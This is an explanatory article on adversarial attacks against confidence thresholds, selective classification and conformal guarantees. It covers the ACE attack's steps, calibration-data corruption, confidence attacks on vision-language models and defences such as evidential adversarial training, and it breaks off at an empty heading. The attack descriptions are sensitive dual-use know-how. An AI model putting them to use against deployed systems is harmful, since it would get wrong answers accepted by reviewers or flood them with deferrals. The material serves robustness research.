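# Adversarial attacks on confidence thresholds and conformal guarantees

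## How confidence thresholds and conformal guarantees work, and what an attacker changes

A machine-learning system with a confidence threshold acts on its prediction only when its certainty score is high enough. Below the threshold, it abstains or defers the case to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank whose credit model leaves difficult loan applications to a banker. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, also uses a threshold. It returns a set of candidate answers, and a theorem guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

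In both methods, the operator sets the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs, which is sound as long as later inputs resemble the sample. An adversarial attacker deliberately breaks this resemblance by altering an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to change the model's output. If the system uses a threshold, the attacker can target the confidence score as well as the predicted label. The error rate the operator measured beforehand may then no longer hold for the inputs the system accepts.

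### Selective classification

A classifier f takes an input x and returns a label. A selective classifier adds a confidence function κ and a threshold θ. It answers f(x) when κ(x) ≥ θ and abstains or defers otherwise. Geifman and El-Yaniv write this decision as g(x) in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), where g(x) is 1 for an answer and 0 for an abstention. The inputs with g(x) = 1 make up the confident region.

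The usual choice for κ is the softmax response, the largest score from the last layer of a neural classifier. This layer, the softmax, gives every class a positive score, and the scores sum to one. The method uses the softmax response only to rank inputs from least to most certain, even though it looks like a probability.

Two quantities describe how such a system performs on a population of inputs, with E standing for the average over that population:

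- acceptance rate: φ = E[g(x)], the share of inputs that the system answers
- selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ, where y is the true label and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one

With this loss, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given. Raising θ lowers the acceptance rate and usually lowers the selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against acceptance rate as θ varies. The operating point is the threshold the operator picks, together with the acceptance rate and risk measured there. The operator can cap the risk and maximize the acceptance rate, or fix the acceptance rate and minimize the risk. For a fixed rate, as Pugnana and colleagues describe, the threshold is a percentile of confidence on held-out data. To answer 80% of inputs, the operator sets θ at the 20th percentile.

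"Coverage" means the acceptance rate in selective classification, but in conformal prediction it means the probability that a prediction set contains the truth. Here it always has the conformal meaning, except in the name "risk-coverage curve", which comes from selective classification.

An accurate classifier can still be bad at ranking its answers by confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, examined 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. At a 2% error rate, one model could answer 61.9% of the images and another only 36.2%. A third, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got below 5% error at any threshold. At high thresholds, its error rate rose with the threshold, because its most confident answers were wrong more often than its moderately confident ones. Cattelan and Silva then replaced its confidence function with one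 that rescales the network's raw outputs, and without retraining it reached 2% error while answering 55.3% of the images. The ordering of confidence is therefore a separate property from accuracy, and an attacker can damage it without changing any predicted label.

### Choosing a threshold with a statistical bound

An operator tests a classifier on 1,000 held-out cases with known labels. At some confidence threshold, the classifier answers 800 of them and gets 8 wrong, a selective risk of 1%. This result doesn't quite justify promising 1% on future cases, because another 1,000 cases might have produced 14 errors, and because the operator probably tried several thresholds and kept the one that looked best.

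Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with both problems. The user states a target risk r∗ and a failure probability δ. Their algorithm sorts the m held-out cases by confidence and runs a binary search over thresholds, which takes about log₂ m steps. Each step counts the answered cases, N, and the wrong ones among them, k, and then solves for the error rate b in

Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(N, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ m⌉

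where C(N, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. The solution is therefore the largest error rate that remains reasonably compatible with so few observed errors. Dividing δ by the number of steps pays for having looked at several thresholds. If b is below r∗ the search tries a more permissive threshold; otherwise it tries a stricter one. The chance that the true selective risk exceeds the final bound is less than δ.

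For the 800 answers with 8 errors, δ = 0.05 and ten search steps, b is about 2.3%, which is the highest error rate consistent with the operator's guarantee at this δ. The gap between the bound and the observed error rate narrows with more data. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 held-out images, r∗ = 1% and δ = 0.001. Their bound was 0.99%. On fresh test images, the classifier answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong.

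Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a variant for when the error rate does not always fall as the threshold gets stricter. It starts at the strictest threshold and relaxes it until just before the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. The binomial calculation is the same, and the main assumption is still that the held-out and later cases are independent draws from one distribution. The δ in the guarantee accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative held-out sample, but not for a change in the later cases.

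### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is low when label y fits input x well and high when it fits badly. A simple one is 1 minus the softmax score of y. Split conformal prediction, the most common version, uses separate data for training and calibration. With 99 calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate of α = 0.1, it works as follows.

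1. Train the model on other data and freeze it.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each of the 99 calibration cases.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The threshold q is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels with a score of at most q. This is the prediction set.

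If q is 0.85, the set contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15, which might be one label for an easy photograph and six for a hard one. The theorem guarantees that the conformal coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least 1 − α, which is 90% here.

The proof assumes only one thing about the data, exchangeability, so this is the only place an attacker can undermine it. Exchangeability means that shuffling the calibration cases and the test case would not change their joint distribution. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that label's score, s_test, is no larger than q. When s_test is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores, this is the same as s_test having rank 90 or lower. Under exchangeability, and leaving ties aside, s_test is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the probability of rank 90 or lower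 is 90/100.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The argument also doesn't depend on the model's quality. A poor model gets the same 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are too large to be much use.

The conformal proof assumes that the test input has no special position among the 100. An attacker who looks at the model and alters the test input breaks that assumption, so the proof no longer applies. If the attacker can always push the true label's score above q, its rank is always above 90 and coverage is zero.

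Even without an attacker, the conformal guarantee is limited because it is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random cases. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. Prediction sets that always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one have 90% coverage and satisfy the theorem. An attacker could cause errors in such a system by submitting cases from the small group, without altering any input.

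The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. Long-run coverage varies from one sample to another, following a Beta distribution. With 99 scores and α = 0.1, this distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an operator with an unlucky sample can easily have a long-run coverage of only 86%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the typical range narrows to between 88% and 92%. The Geifman–El-Yaniv bound instead holds for the particular threshold the operator ends up with, except with probability δ.

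### Conformal risk control

Missing the true label is not always the right notion of error. A program that outlines tumours in a scan may find most of the tumour and miss an edge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from the probability of a miss to the average of any loss that is at most B and never grows as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the setting that controls caution, and R̂(λ) the average loss over the n calibration cases. The rule is

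λ̂ = the smallest λ for which n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

and the guarantee is that the expected loss on a new exchangeable case is at most α, provided that the most cautious setting always meets the target. The term B/(n + 1) treats the unseen case as if it might be as bad as possible. When the loss is 1 for a missed label and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to split conformal prediction. In a test on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's pixels and 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

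Without the condition that more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, however small α is. Selective risk fails this condition, as the curve of EfficientNet-V2-XL shows, so an operator cannot simply plug it into the formula. The operator can instead count a loss whenever the system answers and is wrong, and average over all incoming cases rather than only the answered ones. This loss never increases as the threshold rises, but the resulting guarantee is weaker. In the example of 1,000 cases, it applies to the 8 errors per 1,000 incoming cases, or 0.8%, and not to the error rate among answered cases.

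Work from 2026 loosens the requirement that the loss be monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the classical proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotone loss makes the chosen setting stable, and the second shows that stability controls the risk, so the second step also applies to other stable procedures. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives finite-sample guarantees for a finite grid of settings, which are useful when the calibration sample is large relative to the grid. The basic results in both papers still assume exchangeability, which an attacker violates.

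### Describing the attacker

A guarantee against attack needs a statement of what the attacker can do. The standard device is the perturbation ball, the set of altered inputs that the attacker can produce from a clean one, usually everything within a distance r:

B_r(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r}

For images, distance is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. A certificate is a proof that no input within the allowed distance of the original can change the model's output or a score by more than a stated amount. Randomized smoothing is one way to get certificates. It averages the model's output over random noise added to the input, so the averaged output can change only slowly as the input changes.

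Given a ball that contains the attacker's perturbations, Angelopoulos and colleagues repair conformal risk control by replacing each calibration loss with the worst loss that any perturbation in the ball could cause, then applying the same formula. This works because the worst-case loss of a case depends only on the clean input and its label, and clean cases are still exchangeable. An attacker who then perturbs the input within the ball cannot cause a loss greater than this worst-case loss.

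The difficulty is then determining the worst-case loss. For a neural network, a search can find a damaging perturbation, but seldom one that is provably the worst. Calibration losses from such a search may therefore be too low, which would make the threshold too lax against a better attacker. Losses from a certificate err on the safe side, but they are often higher than any real attacker could cause, so the system produces larger prediction sets or defers more often.

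Angelopoulos and Bates present a bound on how much conformal coverage can fall when data drift, but it is a poor tool for attacks because it ignores how small a change is. The bound uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same event. With 99 equally weighted calibration scores, coverage drops by at most about twice that distance. A distance of 0.05 therefore reduces a 90% guarantee to roughly 80%, and a distance of 0.45 reduces it to almost nothing. An attacker can create a distance close to 1 by adding a pattern that no camera would produce and that is too faint for anyone to see.

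Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and the threshold, and can calculate how each small change to the input would move the confidence. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a full list of scores or just an answer or a refusal. Even a refusal is informative, because the attacker can keep submitting variants until one is accepted. A valid certificate holds against both kinds of attacker inside the ball. An experiment measures only how the system fared against the attack tested, and a stronger attack may do better.

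Restricting the attacker to the ball covers only someone who takes an ordinary input and alters it slightly. It leaves out attackers who compose an input from scratch or who pick ordinary inputs that the system handles badly.

Most of the literature on these attacks concerns test time, when the threshold is already set and the attacker changes the inputs that follow. An attacker might instead alter the calibration data, where a few changes can matter when there are only 99 scores. If the attacker lowers the ten highest calibration scores to zero, the 90th smallest score is now the one that used to be 80th, and conformal coverage on clean inputs falls from 90% to 80%. If the attacker instead raises any ten scores to an enormous value, the 90th smallest is one of those ten, and every prediction set contains every label. Using worst-case losses over test inputs doesn't protect against either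 change, because the operator computes those losses from the corrupted calibration data.

### One thousand cases under attack

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the system answers 800 and gets 8 wrong. It defers the other 200, of which it would have got 92 wrong. Without deferral, the classifier would therefore get 10% of all cases wrong. Deferral lowers the error rate among answered cases to 1%.

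Now an attacker alters some inputs to raise the classifier's confidence without changing its predicted labels. This lifts 60 of the 92 hidden errors over the threshold. The system then answers 860 cases and gets 68 wrong, so selective risk is 68/860, or 7.9%. The classifier's accuracy is still 90%, so a test of accuracy alone would not detect the attack. The risk-coverage curve that the operator measured on benign data still gives a risk of 1% at this threshold, and even the cautious bound of 2.3% is far too low.

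The opposite attack lowers the classifier's confidence on cases it gets right. It might, for example, push 400 of the 792 correct answers below the threshold.

| | No attack | 60 errors made confident | 400 correct cases made uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 800 | 860 | 400 |
| Wrong among the answered | 8 | 68 | 8 |
| Deferred | 200 | 140 | 600 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 86% | 40% |
| Selective risk | 1% | 7.9% | 2% |

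An attacker who makes errors confident does direct harm, because somebody acts on a wrong answer that the system presented as reliable. Raising nine errors above the threshold, under 1% of the traffic, is enough to bring the selective risk above 2%. Making correct cases uncertain reduces the system's usefulness, because reviewers who expected 200 cases now have 600. Selective risk doubles in that column too, although the attacker has added no errors, because the same 8 errors are now among half as many answers.

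An operator who watches only the acceptance rate would immediately notice a drop from 80% to 40%, but might ignore a rise to 86%. An attacker can hide even that rise by combining the two methods, raising the confidence of 60 errors above the threshold and lowering that of 60 correct answers below it. The acceptance rate then stays at 80%, but 68 of the 800 accepted answers (8.5%) are wrong. To notice, the operator would need true labels for recent answers, but labels for cases the system answered on its own may arrive late or never.

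Attacks on conformal prediction work in the same two directions. An attacker can raise the true label's nonconformity score until the label drops out of the prediction set, or lower the scores of false labels until the set contains too many to be useful. Defences usually reduce one problem but worsen the other. A stricter confidence threshold rejects some errors whose confidence an attacker has raised, but it also defers more legitimate cases, even when nobody is attacking.

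## An attack on ImageNet classifiers that reorders confidence and leaves accuracy unchanged

The combined attack in the example of 1,000 cases, which raises the confidence of errors and lowers that of correct answers, also works on real image classifiers. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) presents a version called Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). ACE never changes a predicted label, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. After the strongest attack on one ImageNet classifier with 77.67% accuracy, nearly all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

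### How ACE works

The softmax response roughly measures how far an image lies from the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. ACE moves correctly classified images closer to the boundary without pushing them across it, and moves misclassified images further away.

1. Ask the classifier for its predicted label and compare this with the true label.
2. Calculate, for every pixel, whether a higher value would raise or lower the confidence in the predicted label.
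3. If the prediction is correct, shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, shift every pixel by ε in the direction that raises confidence.
4. Check the predicted label again. If it has changed, halve ε and retry, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, leave the image alone.

In one demonstration, the classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a tank with high confidence and mislabelled a photograph of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it still labelled both as tanks, but its confidence was higher for the binoculars than for the real tank.

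An ordinary adversarial attack succeeds only if its perturbation is large enough to push an image across the decision boundary. ACE has no such minimum, because a selective classifier depends on the order of its confidence scores. The attack does some damage as soon as one wrong prediction gets a higher score than one correct prediction, since any threshold that accepts the correct one then also accepts the wrong one. Larger perturbations cause more of these reversals.

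Galil and El-Yaniv illustrate why an operator might miss this attack with a company that lends only to applicants whom its model confidently expects to repay. An attacker wants the company to lend to people who will default. If the attacker flips the model's predictions, its accuracy drops and a monitor can raise an alarm. The confidence threshold may also stop many of the flipped cases, because an application pushed just over the decision boundary gets low confidence. ACE instead raises the model's confidence in defaulters it already mistakes for good borrowers, so accuracy doesn't change and the monitor doesn't detect the attack.

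### The worst possible risk-coverage curve

Galil and El-Yaniv summarize the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all acceptance rates. They multiply the area by 1,000, and lower values are better. The result is hard to interpret without knowing its worst possible value, which is easy to calculate from the classifier's error rate e.

Suppose an attacker has managed to rank every error above every correct answer. While the acceptance rate c is below e, the system accepts only errors, so its selective risk is 1. Once c exceeds e, it has accepted all the errors and every further answer is correct, so its selective risk is e/c. The area is therefore

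e · 1 + ∫ (from e to 1) of (e/c) dc = e − e ln e = e(1 − ln e)

EfficientNetB0 has 77.67% accuracy, so e = 0.2233. Its worst possible area is 0.558, or 558 on the scale of Galil and El-Yaniv. If the confidence scores were random, selective risk would be e at every acceptance rate and the area would be 223. A perfect ranking, with every error ranked below every correct prediction, would give 27. The classifier's area without an attack is 69.1.

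### Results on ImageNet

The experiments used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and five pretrained classifiers. In the white-box setting, the attacker calculates step 2 on the target network itself. In the black-box setting, the attacker can query the target only for its predicted labels, and calculates step 2 on a substitute, an ensemble of ten other ResNet50-type networks. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε went up to 0.05 in the black-box attacks and up to 0.005 in the white-box attacks on the softmax response.

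The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (×1000) at the largest of these values in each setting. The columns for random and worst possible order follow from each classifier's accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy | No attack | Random order | Black-box | White-box | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 223 | 300.9 | 553.3 | 558 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 229 | 359.7 | 521.6 | 566 |
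| ResNet50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 240 | 456.6 | 555.4 | 582 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 265 | 298.2 | 572.3 | 617 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 282 | 317.8 | 624.8 | 638 |

The white-box attack comes within 1% of the ceiling for EfficientNetB0 and within 8% for the other four. A stronger attack on these classifiers could therefore do little more harm by this measure. The black-box attack is much weaker, but it still makes the confidence ranking of all five worse than random. It does the most damage to ResNet50, probably because the substitute networks had the same architecture.

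These attacks need only very small perturbations. With ε = 0.0005, the white-box attack raised the area for EfficientNetB0 to 291.5, which is worse than random. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour channel, so one level is about 0.004 and this perturbation is an eighth of a level. Saving the image as an ordinary file would erase it, so the attacker would have to feed pixel values directly to the network. A shift of 0.005 would survive as a change of one level.

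A smaller ε sometimes did more harm. When VGG16 answered more than 60% of the images, the black-box attack caused a higher selective risk with ε = 0.005 than with ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that one long step can overshoot and suggest many short steps instead, as later attacks have done.

The area describes the ranking across all thresholds, but it doesn't give the error rate at a threshold the operator fixed beforehand on clean images.

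### Ensembles, dropout and SelectiveNet

The softmax response of a single network is the simplest confidence score, and other scores might be harder to attack. Deep ensembles, which average the softmax scores of several separately trained networks, helped against small perturbations. With ε = 0.0005 in the white-box setting, the area was 269 for a single ResNet50, 176.9 for an ensemble of three and 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. With ε = 0.005 the advantage mostly disappeared, and the attack raised the area for the ensemble of ten from 63 to 510.5. In the black-box setting, the area for an ensemble of five reached 381 when the substitute networks were also ResNet50s, and 290.8 when they had other architectures.

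Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network many times on one image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is. An attacker can target that uncertainty score or the ordinary softmax score with dropout turned off. The softmax attack did more damage at larger ε. For MobileNetV2 with 30 runs per image, it raised the area from 94.7 to 622.9, while the attack on the uncertainty score raised it to 587.6. In the black-box setting, dropout gave some protection. MobileNetV2's area was 275.2 with dropout and 317.8 with the plain softmax score, but 275.2 is still about as bad as a random order. Using 30 runs instead of 10 made almost no difference in the black-box setting.

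SelectiveNet has an additional output, the selector, that learns which inputs to reject for a chosen acceptance rate. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it with white-box access on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet. They kept the acceptance rate at its clean value and measured selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs. Before the attacks, SelectiveNet with a VGG16 network accepted 77.8% of the images and misclassified 0.67% of those. An attack on the selector raised the selective risk to 7.72%, and an attack on the softmax score raised it to 8.29%.

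An error rate of 8.29% is nearly the highest this classifier could reach, although it is much lower than the ImageNet results. The classifier gets 6.46% of all images wrong, so if it accepted all of its errors, the selective risk would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%. With a ResNet18 network, the selective risk rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, and the maximum is 7.98%. In both cases the selector accepted almost every error, whereas it had rejected most of them before the attack.

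### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, is the usual defence against attacks that change labels. Galil and El-Yaniv found that it did not significantly improve robustness to ACE, but they base this on a single network, an EfficientNetB0 trained with a method called AdvProp, and their results are more mixed than this conclusion implies.

At ε = 0.0005 in the white-box setting, adversarial training halved the area from 291.5 to 144.7, so the ranking remained better than random. At ε = 0.005 the area was 569.9, close to the maximum of 574 for this network's accuracy and slightly higher than the ordinary network's 553.3. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that adversarial training concentrates on perturbations large enough to change a label, and that training on ACE's smaller ones might work better. Methods other than AdvProp have the same problem.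 *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found that several newer training methods improve accuracy under attack but worsen the ranking of uncertainty.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker using ACE needs the true label of every image to know whether to raise or lower the classifier's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks, since true labels may be hard to obtain. They suggest that the attacker could get labels from another accurate model, or could ignore the true labels and raise the confidence of every prediction of one type. Against the lender, the second approach would make every approval more confident and every rejection less so. They tested neither variant.

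The attacked classifiers are also old, and the attack takes only one step per image. Later work has covered newer models and used stronger attacks.

### Tests on newer models

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested an attack with the same rule as ACE on vision transformers, a more recent type of image classifier. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, the attack raised one transformer's calibration error from 0.064 to 0.616 while its accuracy stayed at 93.5%. This black-box attack needed about 105 queries per image on average. A larger transformer with nearly the same accuracy reached a calibration error of 0.531, but size and vulnerability had no clear relation across architectures.

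Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it. For a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100 and images with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten points took 8.5 queries on average, while raising it took 36.5. It is therefore easier for an attacker to flood human reviewers with correct cases than to get errors accepted.

Obadinma and colleagues also tested whether standard detectors of adversarial images can detect attacks that change only confidence. On CIFAR-100, one detector's accuracy fell from 98% against an ordinary black-box attack to 65.5% against the confidence-only version. On a traffic-sign benchmark, the same detector still caught nearly all the white-box confidence attacks. Confidence attacks are therefore often harder to detect than ordinary ones, but an operator who checks the images has some chance of finding them.

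The most thorough recent test is on vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three benchmarks, and required the model's full answer to stay identical, character for character. They name ACE as the closest predecessor of their attack. Their perturbations could change a pixel by up to 8/255, about six times the 0.005 used by the white-box attacks in the ImageNet table, and some are visible on close inspection.

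Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured the ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. They tested seven confidence scores, some based on the probabilities of the answer's words and others on the model's internal activity. Before the attack, the median of this probability across the seven scores was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. With known labels, the attack pushed 83 of the 84 combinations of score, model and benchmark below 0.5, most of them close to zero. The remaining combination fell to 0.52, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

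Half the predictions in their test sets are wrong, so the error rate e is 0.5 and the worst possible area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.847. For a score that combines several of the others, the attack raised the average area from 0.288 to 0.823, and in one case the area reached 0.846. A white-box attacker could again reverse the ranking almost completely, five years after ACE and on quite different models.

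Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested an attacker without labels, which uses the model's original confidence to guess which answers are correct. It lowers the confidence of confident answers and raises that of uncertain ones. The attack works better when the original confidence is more informative. They ran this test on two scores, and the ranking measure fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is worse than chance in every case. The damage is far smaller than with true labels, but the result suggests that ACE's need for labels is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2021.

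Unlike the ImageNet experiments, this study also held the threshold fixed. The researchers set it on clean images so that the system would accept 10% of wrong answers, then attacked a different confidence score of the same model from the one the system used. In the worst case, 84.8% of the wrong answers moved from rejected to accepted. Adjusted for the model's normal error rate on that benchmark, its accuracy would be 89.5% if it answered everything. The threshold raised accuracy among accepted answers to 96.1% on clean images, but the attack lowered it to 65.4%. Under attack, the system did worse than one with no threshold in eight of the twelve pairs of model and benchmark. When the attacker targeted the score the system used, it did worse in all twelve.

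An operator could take the confidence from a separate model that checks the answers, but this helps only as long as the attacker cannot probe the checker. On average over twelve pairings, the checker scored 0.655 on clean images and 0.571 on images altered to fool only the answering model. The average fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the checker for its confidence scores, and to 0.223 when the attacker had full access to it. The last figure covers only the nine pairings where the researchers could calculate the checker's gradients exactly.

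The attack on vision-language models requires the answering model's parameters and a new calculation for each image, and the resulting perturbations transfer poorly to other models. It therefore lacks the black-box success that ACE had on ImageNet, and little can be inferred from these results about a model whose parameters are secret. Recompressing the image as a JPEG at quality 50 also weakened the attack, reducing the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by between a quarter and two thirds.

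## Training classifiers to reject or defer under attack

Since ordinary adversarial training protects labels better than confidence scores, some newer methods also train the decision to accept, reject or defer. Researchers have measured how well these methods withstand particular attacks, but the methods provide no certified guarantee for individual inputs.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac and colleagues consider a system that answers when its uncertainty u is at most a threshold τ. Adversarial selective risk is the error rate among the attacked inputs that the system answers:

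R_adv(τ) = P(the answer to x′ is wrong | u(x′) ≤ τ)

where x′ is the attacker's version of an input x. The goal is to minimize this risk while still answering at least a chosen share of attacked inputs. Without a target acceptance rate, a system could get a very low risk by refusing almost everything.

Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) changes the network's output to an amount of evidence e_c ≥ 0 for each class c. The numbers α_c = e_c + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class c is α_c/S, where S is the sum of the α_c. With three classes, evidence of (8, 0, 0) gives α = (9, 1, 1) and probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9%, while no evidence gives each class a probability of one third. The uncertainty u is the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one class dominates.

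Each training step works as follows.

1. Compute log α_c for every class on the clean image.
2. Search the perturbation ball for an altered image that changes these logarithms as much as possible. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the most damaging direction and returns to the ball whenever it leaves.
3. Adjust the network to reduce L_EV + β · D. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images and penalizes evidence for wrong classes. The second, D, is the evidence-alignment loss, which measures how far the logarithms for the altered image still differ from the clean ones. The weight β balances the two.

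Limiting changes in the logarithms limits changes in both the probabilities and the total evidence S. If an attack moves no log α_c by more than ρ, then S changes by at most a factor of e^ρ and each probability by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, no probability can rise by more than 22%. The entropy then changes little, and the system makes the same decision on any input whose entropy was not already near τ. Training only reduces the differences that PGD finds on training images, so it does not certify the decision on a new image, where ρ could be much larger.

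### Results for evidential training

Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two network architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three random seeds. Most tests allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that try to change the predicted label.

They measured ranking with a variant of the area under the risk-coverage curve that counts wrong accepted answers as a share of all cases rather than of accepted ones. Lower values are better. If a classifier gets a share e of the attacked images wrong, a random order gives an area of e/2 and a perfect order gives e²/2. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the larger network with basic augmentation. Areas are multiplied by 100, and the last column is calculated from the attacked accuracy.

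| Method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attacked area | Area with perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32 | 11.70 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26 | 9.75 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27 | 9.60 |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70 | 9.95 |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, two later methods, train the network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. They are more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, but their areas are 1.5 and 1.7 above the best possible value, compared with 0.6 for standard adversarial training and 0.75 for EV-AT. EV-AT therefore ranks its answers about as well as standard adversarial training does. Its accuracy under attack is close to that of the newest method, and its clean accuracy is higher than that of the other three.

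The results are less encouraging at specific operating points. With another augmentation, AugMix, and errors among accepted answers capped at 5%, TRADES-AWP could answer only 26% of attacked images and IKL-AT 23%. Sournac and colleagues report that EV-AT answered substantially more.

EV-AT was also tested with individual parts removed or replaced. Averaged over clean and attacked images with AugMix, the full method had 71.51% accuracy and an area of 6.67. Without the alignment loss, accuracy fell to 20.11%. EV-AT also uses adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's parameters during training. Without it, the area rose to 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 of standard adversarial training. Replacing the search in step 2 with an ordinary attack on the label improved the area slightly, to 6.38. The benefit seems to come from aligning the logarithms, together with weight perturbation,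 and not from the way EV-AT generates its attacks.

### Learning to defer among several experts

A system that can defer to several experts must choose which one receives each case, and an attacker can interfere with this choice too. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems built in two stages. The operator first trains a main model and assembles the experts, which may be people or other models. The operator then keeps these agents fixed and trains a router, which scores every agent for each case and sends the case to the agent with the highest score. The cost c_j of choosing agent j is 1 if it would answer wrongly and 0 if correctly, plus any consultation fee.

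A small perturbation can change the router's scores enough to send the case to a different agent. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to move cases to any agent that will do worse, while in a targeted attack, the attacker picks the agent. Montreuil and colleagues give the example of a specialist who is paid per case and shares the income with the attacker.

They assume that the perturbation affects only the router, so every agent answers as it would on the clean input. This is reasonable when the agent is a doctor looking at a scan with invisible noise, but it can overstate the system's robustness when the main model reads the same altered pixels.

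Their defence is called SARD, short for smooth adversarial regularized deferral. It starts by rewriting the cost of the router's choice. Let τ_j be the total cost of all agents except j, and let J be the number of experts, not counting the main model. Then

cost of the chosen agent = Σ_j τ_j · 1[router does not choose j] − (J − 1) · Σ_j c_j

where 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are two experts and no fees, and only expert 1 would answer correctly. The weights τ are 1 for the main model, 2 for expert 1 and 1 for expert 2, so the largest penalty is for failing to choose expert 1. Choosing expert 1 costs 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and choosing the main model costs 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

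SARD makes the loss robust by replacing each bracket with its worst value in the perturbation ball, using a separate perturbation for every agent. If the attacker can steer this case away from each agent in turn, the loss is 1 + 2 + 1 − 2 = 2, although no single choice can incur a loss greater than 1. The robust loss is therefore an upper bound that may overstate the actual loss.

The brackets jump between 0 and 1, which makes them unsuitable for gradient-based training. SARD substitutes a smooth surrogate loss for each agent:

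Φ(r/ρ, x, j) + ν · max over x′ in the ball of ‖Δ(x′, j) − Δ(x, j)‖

The first term is an ordinary classification loss on the clean input, with the router's scores r divided by a constant ρ. In the second term, Δ lists the gaps between agent j's score and the other agents' scores, so the term penalizes changes in these gaps under attack. A larger ν puts more weight on robustness.

### The consistency guarantee

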